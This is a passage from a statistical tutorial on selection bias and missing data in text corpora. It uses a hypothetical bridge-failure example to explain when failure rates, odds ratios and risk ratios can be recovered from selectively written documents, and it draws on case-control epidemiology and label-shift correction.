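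Now add the town's budget. Poor towns replace their bridges less often and also maintain them badly:

```
S ← Region → Age ← Budget → Failure
              ↓                ↑
              └────────────────┘
```

Age is now a collider between Region and Budget, and conditioning on it opens the path. Suppose there are 3,000 old bridges: 1,000 in rich northern towns, 1,000 in poor northern towns and 1,000 in poor southern towns. Rich southern towns have replaced all of theirs. If 2% of the old bridges in rich towns fail and 8% of those in poor towns do, 180 fail in total, or 6%. Writers cover 10% of northern bridges and 50% of southern ones, whether or not they fail. The corpus then has 700 documents about old bridges, and 50 of them (7.1%) are about failures.

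The failure rate is wrong even though nobody chose these bridges for their outcome. Checking only whether people are more likely to write about bridges that fail would not have revealed the error.

### When the overall rate is recoverable

Theorem 1 also applies when there is no X. The overall failure rate P(y) is then recoverable if and only if Failure and S are independent. They would be independent if entry depended only on which website hosted a report, and the website had nothing to do with bridges.

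When this fails, Corollary 2 of the same paper identifies a joint distribution including the outcome that may still be recoverable. Call a variable "upstream" of S if it affects entry directly or through other variables, and define "upstream" of the outcome in the same way. Call a variable "selection-side" if it is S itself, or if it is upstream of S but not of the outcome. Let A be the set of the outcome's causes that have an arrow into a selection-side variable. The joint distribution of the outcome and its other causes, given A, is recoverable if and only if the outcome is not upstream of S.

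When inspectors choose bridges by age, A contains only Age, and the corollary gives the failure rate by age. In the diagram with budgets, A contains only Region, so the corpus gives the correct failure rate for old bridges within each region, 5% in the north (10 of 200 documents) and 8% in the south (40 of 500). To combine these into the true 6%, the analyst needs to know that two-thirds of old bridges are in the north. That share has to come from external data, because only two-sevenths of the documents about old bridges concern northern ones. The analyst can recover the overall rate P(y) from the corpus alone only when A is empty.

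The paper's supplement turns this into a procedure that lists recoverable distributions, so an analyst doesn't have to test them one at a time. The procedure reports failure immediately if an arrow runs directly from the outcome to S. Otherwise it removes S and then the other variables that are not upstream of the outcome, working backward from the end of the diagram. At each step it updates which distributions are still recoverable.

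Text about events usually fails the corollary's condition. Scheduled inspection reports might satisfy it, provided no later stage favours the dramatic ones. A news archive will not, so neither the overall failure rate nor the rate by age is recoverable from its documents. The share of failed bridges that are old is still recoverable, because it conditions on Failure.

All these results also require that every relevant kind of unit have some chance of being documented. If inspectors never reported on new bridges, the diagram with selection on age would still pass the test, but the corpus would contain no new bridges to count.

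### Attributes that documents leave out

The same kind of reasoning works for the mention indicator R. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, draw each missing value's cause as a variable in the diagram and call the result a missingness graph. (They reverse the coding of R, using 1 for a missing value.) In one of their examples, a school surveys teenagers of 15 to 18, who are reluctant to give their weight. The school knows everyone's age, so it can compute the obesity rate at each age from the pupils who answered, then average those rates in proportion to the number of all pupils of each age.

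Statisticians, confusingly, call data "missing at random" if the absence of a value depends only on things that are fully recorded. Data are "missing completely at random" if the absence depends on nothing in the data, as when pupils lose their questionnaires. All other missing data are "missing not at random".

**Mention that depends on a recorded variable.** Suppose every document about a bridge states whether it failed, and only the outcome affects whether the writer brings up the welds:

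```
Bad welds → Failure → R
               ↓
               S
```

Of the 653 documents, 178 (27.3%) are about badly welded bridges. These are all 162 documents about failures and 16 of the 491 about sound bridges. Writers mention the welds in half of the documents about failures and in a quarter of the others. That gives about 81 documents reporting bad welds on failed bridges, 4 reporting bad welds on sound ones and 119 reporting good welds. Someone who used only the documents that mention welds would estimate the share with bad welds as 85 out of 204, or 41.7%.

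But Failure separates the welds from R, so within each outcome the documents that mention welds are representative:

P(welds, failure | S = 1) = P(welds | failure, R = 1, S = 1) × P(failure | S = 1)

Bad welds appear in 81 out of 81 failures and in 4 out of 123 sound bridges, or 3.3%. Applying these shares to the 162 documents about failures and the 491 about sound bridges gives 178 bridges with bad welds, or 27.3%, which is the correct share for the corpus. The share in the world is 5%, so the selection through S still has to be corrected for.

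**Mention that depends on the omitted value.** In the earlier example, writers mentioned welds in half of the documents about badly welded bridges and in 4% of the others, which left 89 documents reporting bad welds, 19 reporting good ones and 545 silent. The arrow now runs from weld quality to the indicator of whether welds are mentioned, which Mohan and Pearl call self-masking. If the documents recorded nothing else, those counts would fit 178 badly welded bridges (27.3% of the total). They would fit 538 (82.4%) equally well if writers mentioned welds in 16.5% of all documents regardless of weld quality.

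In Mohan and Pearl's example, very rich and very poor survey respondents hide their incomes. The true distribution of income can't be recovered from the answers alone, however large the sample.

They also show that a further recorded variable can rescue a self-masked one. The bridge documents happen to have such a variable, because each states whether the bridge failed, and in this example failure has no effect of its own on whether the writer mentions welds. Of the 89 documents that report bad welds, 81 are about failures (91%). None of the 19 that report good welds are. Since only the welds affect mention, those percentages hold for the silent documents too. Let w be the share of badly welded bridges in the corpus. Failures make up 24.8% of all documents, so:

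0.248 = 0.91 × w + 0 × (1 − w)

This gives w = 27.3%, which is correct. The equation works only if bad and good welds fail at different rates and failure has no direct effect on R. It no longer holds if reporters look into the welds because a bridge has collapsed.

The same algebra can't undo selection through S using the corpus alone, because that requires the failure rate across all bridges, including those without documents.

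If Gordon and Van Durme are right that writers omit expected values, much of what text leaves out is probably self-masked. In their example of the Canadian citizen, citizenship cannot be used to recover birthplace statistics in the way failure was used for the welds, because citizenship affects whether the writer mentions the birthplace.

Suppose bad welds make a writer more likely to mention corrosion, and heavy corrosion makes a writer more likely to mention the welds, but neither attribute affects its own mention. Mohan and Pearl prove that the joint distribution of the two is recoverable, even though both have missing values. The analyst takes the documents that mention both and gives extra weight to the combinations of weld quality and corrosion that writers seldom report in full.

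Adding one arrow to the diagram can make the joint distribution unrecoverable. According to *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Guo and Nabi, 2026), this happens if writing about corrosion also prompts the writer to discuss the welds. The paper gives an algorithm for larger diagrams of this type. When the algorithm cannot recover the whole distribution, it can show which parts of the mention process are still computable and which statistics those parts are enough to recover. But it needs a diagram of the writers' habits as input, and few people could say with confidence whether one topic prompts another.

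### Signs of selection in the corpus

Selection that depends only on the outcome can't be detected from the bridge documents, because a world without selection by outcome would produce the same documents. Bareinboim and colleagues say selection is rarely detectable, but they mention exceptions. Dai, Qiu and colleagues describe an exception with four variables in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025).

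Here is a version with bridges. Suppose age, length, traffic and cost are independent in the world, and a report must pass four editors. One looks at age and length, another at length and traffic, another at traffic and cost, and the last at cost and age. In the corpus these pairs become associated, and the associations form a square:

```
Age ——— Length
 |         |
Cost —— Traffic
```

Opposite corners are independent when the other two corners are held fixed. Ordinary causes cannot produce this pattern. No corner can be a collider, with two arrows pointing into it, because holding a collider fixed would associate its two neighbours. But if the square has no collider, its arrows must run in a circle, which would make each attribute a cause of itself. Hidden common causes don't help, because each puts an arrowhead at both ends of a side. So, barring a coincidence in the numbers, some selection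 must have acted on all four attributes.

The pattern appears only when selection happens in several stages with different causes. If one editor weighed all four attributes together, attributes at opposite corners would generally be associated too, and the evidence would be lost.

Dai and colleagues look for subtler traces of selection in the covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of variables moves together. They assume linear relationships with normally distributed noise, and selection that depends on weighted sums of the variables. Some covariance patterns remain after selection and can be used to detect it, but others are ambiguous. For example, when data are selected on a weighted sum of four independent variables, the covariances have the same structure as those of four unselected variables that share one hidden cause.

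Dai and colleagues tried the method on the World Values Survey, using 259 questions grouped into 13 topics. The results suggested that social trust affected who took part in Canada, China and Germany, and that attitudes to science also did in China. They call these patterns potential selection. Trusting people plausibly answer more surveys, but the paper does not compare the patterns with data on people who declined.

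Passing such tests is only weak evidence that a text corpus is unbiased, because the tests cannot detect the kind of selection most likely to distort a failure rate.

### Adding assumptions about shape

Theorem 1 covers methods that use only the diagram. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) reviews the extensions since 2014, many of which concern causal effects or use external data. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) instead adds assumptions about the mathematical form of the distributions.

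Their target is the average effect of a treatment in the whole population. They prove that this effect is recoverable if and only if any two models with different effects also have different selected distributions. The 2014 definition uses the same idea, but here the analyst chooses the class of models, which may be much narrower than the set of all models that fit a diagram. A narrower class contains fewer pairs of models that could violate the condition.

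Suppose a newspaper reports every flood above five metres and none below. If flood heights follow a normal curve, the part above five metres determines the whole curve, and therefore the average height of all floods, even though a diagram with an arrow from height to S fails the test. Qiu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for treatment effects when selection is all-or-nothing and the distributions belong to a family of smooth curves that includes the normal one. They also assume no unrecorded common causes of treatment and outcome.

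This offers little help with the bridges, because a yes/no outcome has no curve to extend. Where there is a curve, the assumption is needed exactly where there are no data to check it. Two curves that nearly coincide above five metres can differ widely below that.

### When the diagram is only partly known

So far we have assumed that the analyst has a complete diagram. In practice some arrows are in doubt, and some algorithms try to learn them from data. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data* (Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this still works when values are missing. No variable may directly affect its own absence, no mention indicator may affect another, and there must be no hidden common causes. Complete data must also be enough to determine the diagram. A further assumption about how the missingness behaves lets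 the analyst learn the arrows into R as well. Text breaks the first of these conditions if writers omit what readers expect.

In *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, Chen and Mooij (2026) give a more general result for selection through S. They start from a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the diagrams that imply the same independences in the data and leaves open the arrowheads on which those diagrams differ. Their algorithm takes a causal effect and either returns a formula that is correct for every diagram in the set or reports failure. They prove that whenever the algorithm fails, the effect is impossible to compute under at least one diagram in the set.

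However, it computes effects only within the selected population. For the bridges, it might show how age affects the documented ones, but it would not correct 48.6% to 5%. Chen and Mooij treat recovery for the whole population as a separate problem.

An analyst who doesn't know which diagram is right can apply Theorem 1 to every diagram still under consideration. If X separates Y from S in all of them, P(y | x) equals the frequency of y given x in the corpus. If the separation fails in even one, the statistic can't be recovered on present knowledge, because under that diagram two populations could produce the same documents but have different values of P(y | x). The result usually depends on whether there is an arrow from the outcome to S, which the analyst can seldom rule out from the corpus.

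## What survives when writing depends on the outcome

Suppose the only arrow into S comes from Failure. The corpus then can't give the failure rate among old bridges, but it still gives several other statistics correctly. Each cell of the corpus table equals the matching cell of the world table times a reporting rate g(y), which depends only on the outcome y. The rate is 0.9 for failed bridges and 0.05 for sound ones. Any statistic in which these two rates cancel is the same in the corpus as in the world.

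### Where the reporting rates cancel

Among bridges with the same outcome, every count carries the same reporting rate, which is why 55.6% of failed bridges are old in both the world and the corpus. In general:

P(x | y, S = 1) = P(x, y) g(y) / [P(y) g(y)] = P(x | y)

This is the reverse conditional, meaning the probability of the group given the outcome instead of the outcome given the group.

To compare the two outcomes, it helps to use odds. The odds of failure in a group are the number of failed bridges divided by the number of sound ones. Selection multiplies the top by 0.9 and the bottom by 0.05, so the odds in the corpus are k = 18 times the true odds. For old bridges they rise from 0.053 to 0.947, and for new ones from 0.010 to 0.182. Because k is the same for both groups, it disappears from the odds ratio:

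(100/1,900) / (80/7,920) = (90/95) / (72/396) = 5.21

The ranking of groups by risk survives for the same reason. A group with a higher risk has higher odds, and multiplying all the odds by 18 leaves their order unchanged. But the gaps between their rates change. Groups that fail at rates of 50% and 90% would have rates of 94.7% and 99.4% in the corpus, so it would take many more documents to tell them apart.

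The ranking holds only for groups compared on the same outcome. Homicide and heart disease have different reporting rates, so their order in the news is weak evidence of which kills more people.

| Statistic | World | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failed bridges that are old | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Share of sound bridges that are old | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Odds ratio, old to new | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| Failure rate, all bridges | 1.8% | 24.8% |
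| Failure rate, old bridges | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Failure rate, old minus new | 4.0 points | 33.3 points |
| Risk ratio, old to new | 5.00 | 3.16 |

The risk ratio, in the last row, is the failure rate of old bridges divided by that of new ones. It depends on the odds ratio and on how common failure is:

risk ratio = odds ratio − (odds ratio − 1) × failure rate among old bridges

This gives a risk ratio of 5.21 − 4.21 × 0.05 = 5.00 in the world and 5.21 − 4.21 × 0.486 = 3.16 in the corpus. When an outcome is rare, the true risk ratio is close to the odds ratio. An analyst estimating the true risk ratio should therefore report the corpus's odds ratio, 5.21, rather than its risk ratio.

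Repeated coverage does not change the odds ratio if it also depends only on the outcome. If each failed bridge in the corpus has six documents and each sound bridge has one, there are 540 documents about old bridges that failed and 95 about old bridges that are sound. For new bridges, the counts are 432 and 396. The odds ratio is still 5.21.

But one of the two variables has to be the outcome that the writing depends on. Age and bad welds are linked only by selection, so their odds ratio is 1 in the world but 4.09 in the corpus.

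### Case-control studies

In a case-control study, medical researchers deliberately select on the outcome. They recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), then ask both groups about their past. This saves them from following a large healthy population for years until a few people fall ill. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the diagram X → Y → S, the smallest in which P(y | x) is unrecoverable, can represent this design.

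Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, credit the odds-ratio result to a 1951 paper by the statistician Jerome Cornfield on cancers of the lung, breast and cervix. Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, later restated the argument. Let p₁ be the share of diseased people who smoke and p₂ the share of healthy people who smoke. If the disease is rare, its prevalence among smokers relative to nonsmokers is approximately:

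p₁(1 − p₂) / [(1 − p₁)p₂]

Both shares are reverse conditionals, so the researcher can estimate them without knowing how common the disease is.

In one of Cornfield's examples, 3 of 63 physicians with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 11 of 43 controls. The odds ratio for nonsmokers is 0.145. Cornfield calculated that, at the 95% confidence level, nonsmokers' risk was between 3% and 62% of smokers' risk. Lung cancer patients made up 59% of the sample, but that figure reflects only whom the researchers recruited.

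Researchers can try to recruit smokers and nonsmokers at equal rates within each disease group, but nobody holds newspapers to an equivalent rule. Even in medicine, the estimates can vary widely. All 14 studies of smoking and lung cancer that Cornfield tabulated found a higher risk for smokers, but the odds ratios ranged from 1.2 to 36.4.

According to *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010), the odds ratio and functions of it are the only measures of association that don't depend on how common each group and each outcome is. The paper also proves a more limited result for outcomes that are not yes/no, such as repair costs. If selection depends only on the outcome, the group and the outcome are independent in the sample exactly when they are independent in the population, so an analyst can still test whether there is any association.

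Many case-control studies also match each case with controls who are similar in some respect. Didelez and colleagues reanalyse a study of hormone replacement therapy and transient cerebral ischemia, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain, in which the researchers had matched by age. Among women of the same age, smoking status and history of clotting disorders, the odds ratio for those taking oestrogen, compared with those who had never taken hormones, was 2.07. Age must be held fixed because it affected who entered the sample. The data cannot show how the disease varies with age, since the matching removed that information. Similarly, if a magazine paired every collapsed bridge with a sound one of the same length, readers could not learn from those pairs how the risk of collapse varies with length.

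### When the group also affects coverage

Writers may also prefer some groups to others. Suppose the reporting rate is a product f(x)g(y), where f depends only on the group and g only on the outcome. Writing n(x, y) for the number of bridges in the world, the odds ratio in the corpus is:

[n(old, failed) f(old) g(failed) × n(new, sound) f(new) g(sound)] / [n(old, sound) f(old) g(sound) × n(new, failed) f(new) g(failed)]

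Each of f(old), f(new), g(failed) and g(sound) appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel and leave the odds ratio in the world.

For example, suppose writers cover old bridges at the usual rates, 0.9 for failed bridges and 0.05 for sound ones, and cover new bridges at half those rates. The corpus then has 90 documents about failed old bridges, 95 about sound old ones, 36 about failed new ones and 198 about sound new ones. Its odds ratio is 5.21, the same as the population's. The ranking by risk also stays the same, because f cancels within each group and k is still 18 for both. The reverse conditional changes, since old bridges make up 71.4% of documented failures (90 of 126) but 55.6% of actual failures.

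If every stage between the event and the stored file has a pass rate of the form f(x)g(y), then the overall pass rate, which is their product, also has that form.

### More than two groups or outcomes

The same cancellation works in a table of any size. The logarithm of each count splits into four parts:

log n(x, y) = average + row effect(x) + column effect(y) + interaction(x, y)

A cell's interaction is its log count minus the mean log count of its row and of its column, plus the mean log count of the whole table. Selection adds log f(x) + log g(y) to each cell's log count. The first term is constant along a row and the second is constant down a column, so neither changes the interaction. The argument requires every count and reporting rate to be above zero, because zero has no logarithm.

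Didelez and colleagues point out that these interactions hold the same information as a set of odds ratios, each comparing a cell with a reference group and a reference outcome. Cornfield had used such odds ratios for a table of smoking habits and two types of lung cancer:

| | Nonsmokers | Pipes or cigars only | Cigarettes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidermoid carcinoma | 15 | 13 | 298 | 146 |
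| Adenocarcinoma | 4 | 2 | 31 | 9 |
| No lung cancer (controls) | 56 | 68 | 240 | 154 |

The most frequent combination is cigarettes with epidermoid carcinoma, because the table has as many cancer patients as controls. With ten times as many controls, it would be cigarettes with no cancer, but the odds ratios would stay about the same. The odds ratios for people who smoked only cigarettes, compared with nonsmokers, are 4.64 for epidermoid carcinoma and 1.81 for adenocarcinoma. With only 46 cases of adenocarcinoma, Cornfield found the confidence limits for that type too broad to support any useful statement.

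Raw co-occurrence counts in text have the same defect as the raw counts in this table, and pointwise mutual information, a common correction, does not remove it. This measure is the logarithm of how many times as often two things occur together as they would if they were independent. For "old" and "failed", that ratio is 2.78 in the world but 1.96 in the original corpus of 653 documents. The ratios differ because the correction divides by the overall frequencies of "old" and "failed" in the corpus, and selection has changed both. The interaction between "old" and "failed" is the same in the two tables.

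### When the odds ratio is wrong

Suppose writers cover 90% of failed bridges whatever their age, but 5% of sound old bridges and only 1% of sound new ones, perhaps because people worry about old bridges. The corpus then has 90 failed and 95 sound old bridges, and 72 failed and about 79 sound new ones. The failure rates in the corpus are 48.6% for old bridges and 47.6% for new ones, and the odds ratio is 1.04, so the strong association between age and failure has almost disappeared.

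The size of the error follows from a simple identity:

odds ratio in the corpus = odds ratio in the world × odds ratio of the reporting rates

The reporting ratio is 18 for old bridges and 90 for new ones, so the last term is 18/90 = 0.2 and the product is 5.21 × 0.2 = 1.04. With two groups and two outcomes, the last term equals 1 exactly when the reporting rate factorises as f(x)g(y). The documents give only the product on the right-hand side, so they can't show whether a weak association in the text reflects a weak association in the world or results from differences in reporting.

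Rankings are more robust to selective reporting. Old bridges remain the riskier group in the corpus unless the reporting ratio for new bridges is more than 5.21 times that for old ones. In this example it is 5 times as high, just low enough to preserve the order.

Pooling sources can also break the product form, even when each source satisfies it. Take an inspection archive that covers half of all old bridges and 5% of new ones, whatever their condition, and a news archive that covers 90% of failed bridges and 5% of sound ones, whatever their age. Each archive alone gives an odds ratio of 5.21. If the two choose bridges independently and an analyst counts every bridge that appears in at least one, the coverage rates are:

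| | Failed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 52.5% |
| New | 90.5% | 9.75% |

The odds ratio in the pooled corpus is 1.02. Pooling adds the sources' chances of coverage, and a sum of products is usually not a product. An analyst who knows each document's source can avoid this problem by computing an odds ratio for each source.

### The graphical condition

For a recorded set C of other variables held fixed, Didelez and colleagues show that the odds ratio between X and Y is the same in the sample as in the population if either of two independences holds:

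- Y is independent of S given X and C;
- X is independent of S given Y and C.

Without C, the first is the test from Theorem 1 for recovering P(y | x). The second is new and holds for Age → Failure → S. It can be used because exchanging group and outcome doesn't change the odds ratio.

Sometimes neither independence holds for the odds ratio of interest, but one holds after the analyst also fixes a further variable. Suppose 60% of old bridges and 25% of new ones have rust stains. The stains are harmless, but they attract attention:

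```
Age → Failure → S
 ↓              ↑
Stains ─────────┘
```

Writers cover 90% of failed bridges, 25% of stained sound ones and 5% of clean sound ones.

| In the corpus | Old, failed | Old, sound | New, failed | New, sound | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained | 54 | 285 | 18 | 495 | 5.21 |
| Clean | 36 | 38 | 54 | 297 | 5.21 |
| All | 90 | 323 | 72 | 792 | 3.07 |

Among bridges with the same stains and the same outcome, age does not affect coverage, so the odds ratio within each row is correct for that kind of bridge. Among bridges of the same age, stains are unrelated to failure, so either row's odds ratio is also the odds ratio for all bridges. If the stains were a sign of dangerous corrosion, each row would still be correct for its own kind of bridge, but we could no longer assume that its odds ratio applied to all bridges.

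Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in a longer paper also called *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, turn this reasoning into a complete test for diagrams with an arrow from X to Y. The odds ratio is recoverable if and only if there is a set Z of recorded variables that meets two requirements:

1. With Z fixed, X is independent of S given Y, or Y is independent of S given X.
2. The analyst can then drop the variables in Z one at a time. At each step, given the variables still in Z, the dropped variable must be independent of X given Y, or of Y given X.

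If the target is an odds ratio within groups defined by C, C stays fixed throughout. *A simple criterion for controlling selection bias* (2013) gives a version that runs in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

The shorter 2011 paper applies the approach to a disputed medical finding. Oestrogen can cause vaginal bleeding, and the hypothesis was that women who noticed bleeding were more likely to see a doctor, which would have made oestrogen users over-represented in the data on endometrial cancer. Bleeding has the same role here as the rust stains. If the diagram is right, comparing women with the same bleeding status gives the population's odds ratio.

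The graphical test can be too strict for a merged S. If age and failure both affect coverage, both have arrows into S and the test fails. The odds ratio is still correct if their effects multiply, but a diagram can't show that. Drawing S as two stages solves this if age affects only one stage and failure only the other, because the analyst can then remove the stages one at a time.

Didelez and colleagues show that the odds ratio in the sample measures a causal effect if the variables held fixed also remove confounding. *Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias with multiple exposures* (2024) cites a 2023 proof by Kenah that the causal odds ratio in the source population is identifiable when the outcome influences sampling.

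### Checking whether a reporting rate factorises

The corpus alone can't settle whether its reporting rate has the form f(x)g(y). An analyst has to judge this from how people write, publish and collect documents, and some questions help:

- **Is the outcome more surprising in one group?** If writers leave out what readers expect, the failure of a new bridge may attract more interest than that of an old one. If the reporting ratio were 36 for new bridges and 18 for old ones, the odds ratio would fall from 5.21 to 2.61. Associations that readers already expect would then look too weak.
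- **Do writers already cover nearly every case of the outcome?** No reporting rate can exceed 1. If 90% of failures get a document in every group, extra interest in old bridges can raise coverage only of the sound ones, which breaks the product form. Factorisation is easier to believe when all the rates are low.
- **Does the corpus combine sources with different habits?** If so, compare the odds ratios from the separate sources. A pooled figure far from all of them is a warning.
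- **Does some other attribute attract coverage?** Rust stains, a famous designer or a nearby newspaper office could do so. If the documents record the attribute, hold it fixed and check whether it also passes the second step of the graphical test.
- **Do the documents cover only certain years?** Didelez and colleagues discuss studies that recruit women who became pregnant within a fixed period. Those who took longer must have started trying earlier, when smoking habits may have been different, so smoking and time to pregnancy can be associated without any effect. Bridges that collapsed in one decade raise the same problem for lifespan and building material. Holding the year of construction fixed can help.
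- **Does every combination of group and outcome have documents?** If nobody ever writes about sound new bridges, the corpus has no odds ratio to compare with the world's.
- **Do writers respond to the true outcome or to reports of it?** If false rumours of failure attach to 2% of sound bridges and writers believe them, the odds ratio for recorded failure is 2.41 in both the world and the corpus. Selection has left that figure unchanged, but the odds ratio for true failure is still 5.21.

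## Repairing the estimate with unselected data

When failure alone affects coverage, the documents give the right odds ratio between age and failure, but they fit any failure rate between 0% and 100%. One figure from external data can determine the rate. External data here means data on some of the variables for the whole population, collected without selection, such as a census or a register. Which variables the analyst needs depends on what affects coverage.

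### When the overall failure rate is known

Suppose the transport ministry publishes the failure rate for all bridges, 1.8%. The documents correctly give the share of old bridges among the failed ones (90/162, or 55.56%) and among the sound ones (95/491, or 19.35%). Bayes' rule turns these shares around:

P(failed | old) = 0.5556 × 0.018 / (0.5556 × 0.018 + 0.1935 × 0.982) = 0.010/0.200 = 5.0%

The same calculation gives 1.0% for new bridges. An equivalent method uses the published rate to find the reporting ratio, k. The odds of failure are 162/491 = 0.330 in the corpus and 0.018/0.982 = 0.0183 in the world, so k is 18. Dividing each group's corpus odds by 18 gives its true odds, which convert to its true rate.

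Small errors in the published figure change this method's estimate only slightly. If the ministry reported 2.0% instead of 1.8%, the estimate for old bridges would be 5.5%.

Applying Bayes' rule directly assumes that only the outcome affects coverage. In the earlier rust-stain example, writers covered 25% of stained sound bridges but only 5% of clean ones. Bayes' rule then gives a failure rate of 3.4% for old bridges, because stained bridges are more often old and are over-represented among the sound bridges in the corpus. Bareinboim and colleagues cover this case in their Corollary 3. Among failed bridges, the analyst computes the share of old bridges separately for stained and clean ones, then averages the two shares, weighted by the true proportions of stained and clean bridges among failures. The analyst then repeats the calculation for sound bridges. With 44.4% of failed bridges and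 31.8% of sound ones stained, the shares of old bridges are 55.6% and 19.3%, and the estimated failure rate is again 5%. This method requires the ministry to have recorded stains as well as failures.

Writers may also prefer one age group. When they covered new bridges at half the usual rates, the odds ratio stayed at 5.21, but Bayes' rule would give the wrong failure rate for old bridges, 3.9%. Knowing both totals corrects this, because only one table of 10,000 bridges has 2,000 old ones, 180 failures and an odds ratio of 5.21, and it is the true one. If the reporting rate has the product form f(x)g(y), the odds ratio from the documents and two published totals are enough to recover every failure rate.

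### When another variable drives the reporting

Now suppose nobody chooses bridges for their outcome, but writers pay more attention to busy roads. Heavy traffic also wears bridges out, and busy roads get their bridges replaced sooner:

```
S ← Traffic → Age → Failure
       ↓               ↑
       └───────────────┘
```

| Old bridges | In the world | Failure rate | Reporting rate | Documents | Documents about failures |
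|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On busy roads | 500 | 14% | 50% | 250 | 35 |
| On quiet roads | 1,500 | 2% | 10% | 150 | 3 |
| All | 2,000 | 5% | 20% | 400 | 38 |

In the corpus, 38 of 400 old bridges failed, a rate of 9.5%. By Theorem 1, the population rate can't be recovered from the documents alone, because the path from Failure through Traffic to S stays open when only age is fixed. Fixing traffic as well closes the path, so the corpus rates of 14% for busy roads and 2% for quiet ones are correct. Only the mix of busy and quiet roads is wrong, and a traffic census can supply the correct mix.

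Theorem 2 in the paper by Bareinboim and colleagues states this in general. Suppose there is a set C of variables that the selected data record along with X and Y, and that external data record along with X. If Y is independent of S given X and C, then:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

The proof first splits P(y | x) into an average over the values of C, then uses the independence to condition the first factor on S = 1. For old bridges, the formula gives 0.14 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 5%.

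The weights are P(c | x), not P(c), so they have to describe old bridges. Half of the new bridges are on busy roads, which brings the share for all bridges to 45%. An analyst who used 45% as the weight would wrongly get 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 7.4%. The analyst therefore needs a table of traffic by age, not just a published total for traffic, and at least some documents for each combination of age and traffic.

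### Choosing which variables to obtain

The direct causes of S always work as C if they are available, since fixing them makes S independent of everything else. Often nobody has counted them, but another set may work. In the earlier example of the northern and southern towns, weighting the regional failure rates gave the true 6%. Weighting by the town's budget gives 2% × 1/3 + 8% × 2/3, which is also 6%. Budget has no effect on coverage, but it works because the open path from S to Failure runs through it. If the finance ministry has good records and nobody has mapped the bridges, budget is the better choice.

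With 20 candidate variables there are more than a million possible sets. Theorem 3 replaces the search with one test:

1. List the variables that both the corpus and the external data record.
2. Keep those upstream of X, Y or S, leaving out X, Y and S themselves.
3. Check whether all of these together, along with X, separate Y from S.

If they do, Theorem 2 applies, and if they don't, no other choice from the list will work either. This is not obvious, because adding a collider to a set can open a path. In Bareinboim and colleagues' proof, the upstream part of the diagram becomes a graph without arrowheads, where adding variables to a set never opens a path that the set had blocked.

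The full set of variables is rarely the best choice, because each extra variable splits the documents into smaller cells and requires a more detailed census table. Once the test succeeds, it makes sense to look for the smallest set that still separates Y from S.

If failure itself affects coverage, the test always fails, since no variable can block a direct arrow from Failure to S. Bareinboim and colleagues wrote a recursive procedure that tries to recover P(y | x) in stages. For instance, if no census records C, it looks for another variable that can be used to recover P(c | x), and a third to recover the distribution of that one. It tries all such chains, and also tries splitting joint probabilities into factors. Their Theorem 4 shows that when external data include X but not Y, the procedure recovers P(y | x) only in cases where Theorem 2 already does so in one step.

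Theorem 4 is about that procedure, and the paper says the theorem does not prove that the condition in Theorem 2 is necessary. Another method might succeed where the procedure fails, and one does for the bridges.

### When only the ages are known

Go back to the diagram in which failure alone affects coverage, and suppose nobody has counted failures. The only external data are in a register that lists every bridge with its year of construction, and 20% of the bridges in it are old. Let p be the unknown share of all bridges that failed. Old bridges make up 55.56% of failed bridges and 19.35% of sound ones, and the two groups together must produce the register's 20%:

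0.20 = 0.5556p + 0.1935(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.0065/0.3621 = 1.8%. Bayes' rule then gives a failure rate of 5% for old bridges, even though no source outside the corpus has recorded a failure.

The calculation is fragile because it divides a small difference by a number below 1. If the register is off by one percentage point and puts the share of old bridges at 21%, p rises to 4.6% and the failure rate of old bridges to 12.1%. If it is off by a point in the other direction, p is −1%, which is impossible. Noise in the documents causes similar errors. With only 491 documents about sound bridges, p has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points even if the register is perfect. The standard error would still be about half a point if the country and the corpus were a hundred times larger.

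The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the two shares differ. If age and failure are unrelated, old bridges make up 20% of both groups, the equation becomes 0.20 = 0.20, and every p solves it. If the shares were 22% and 20%, there would be one solution, but an error of one percentage point in the register would change p by 50 percentage points.

An impossible estimate can show that failure alone didn't determine which bridges writers covered. If writers cover new bridges at half the usual rates, old bridges make up 71.4% of documented failures and 32.4% of documented sound bridges. No mixture of those two groups is 20% old, so the equation gives p = −32%, and the analyst knows to stop. A register with three age groups offers a better check because it supplies two equations for the one unknown, and those equations should agree if failure alone determined coverage.

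#### The same calculation in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers know this problem as label shift. Someone trains a classifier on labelled examples and then applies it where the classes occur in different proportions, although the members of each class look the same as before. A model that recognises flu from symptoms faces this when an epidemic begins. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates the new proportions from the classifier's predictions on unlabelled cases. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often members of each class receive each prediction. In the notation of *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), with q for the true proportions, q̃ for the proportions of the predictions and C for the confusion matrix:

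q = C⁻¹q̃

For the bridges, the documents are the labelled examples and the register is the unlabelled data. A crude classifier predicts "failed" for every old bridge and "sound" for every new one, so the equation for the register becomes:

```
[0.20]   [0.556  0.193]   [  p  ]
[0.80] = [0.444  0.807] × [1 − p]
```

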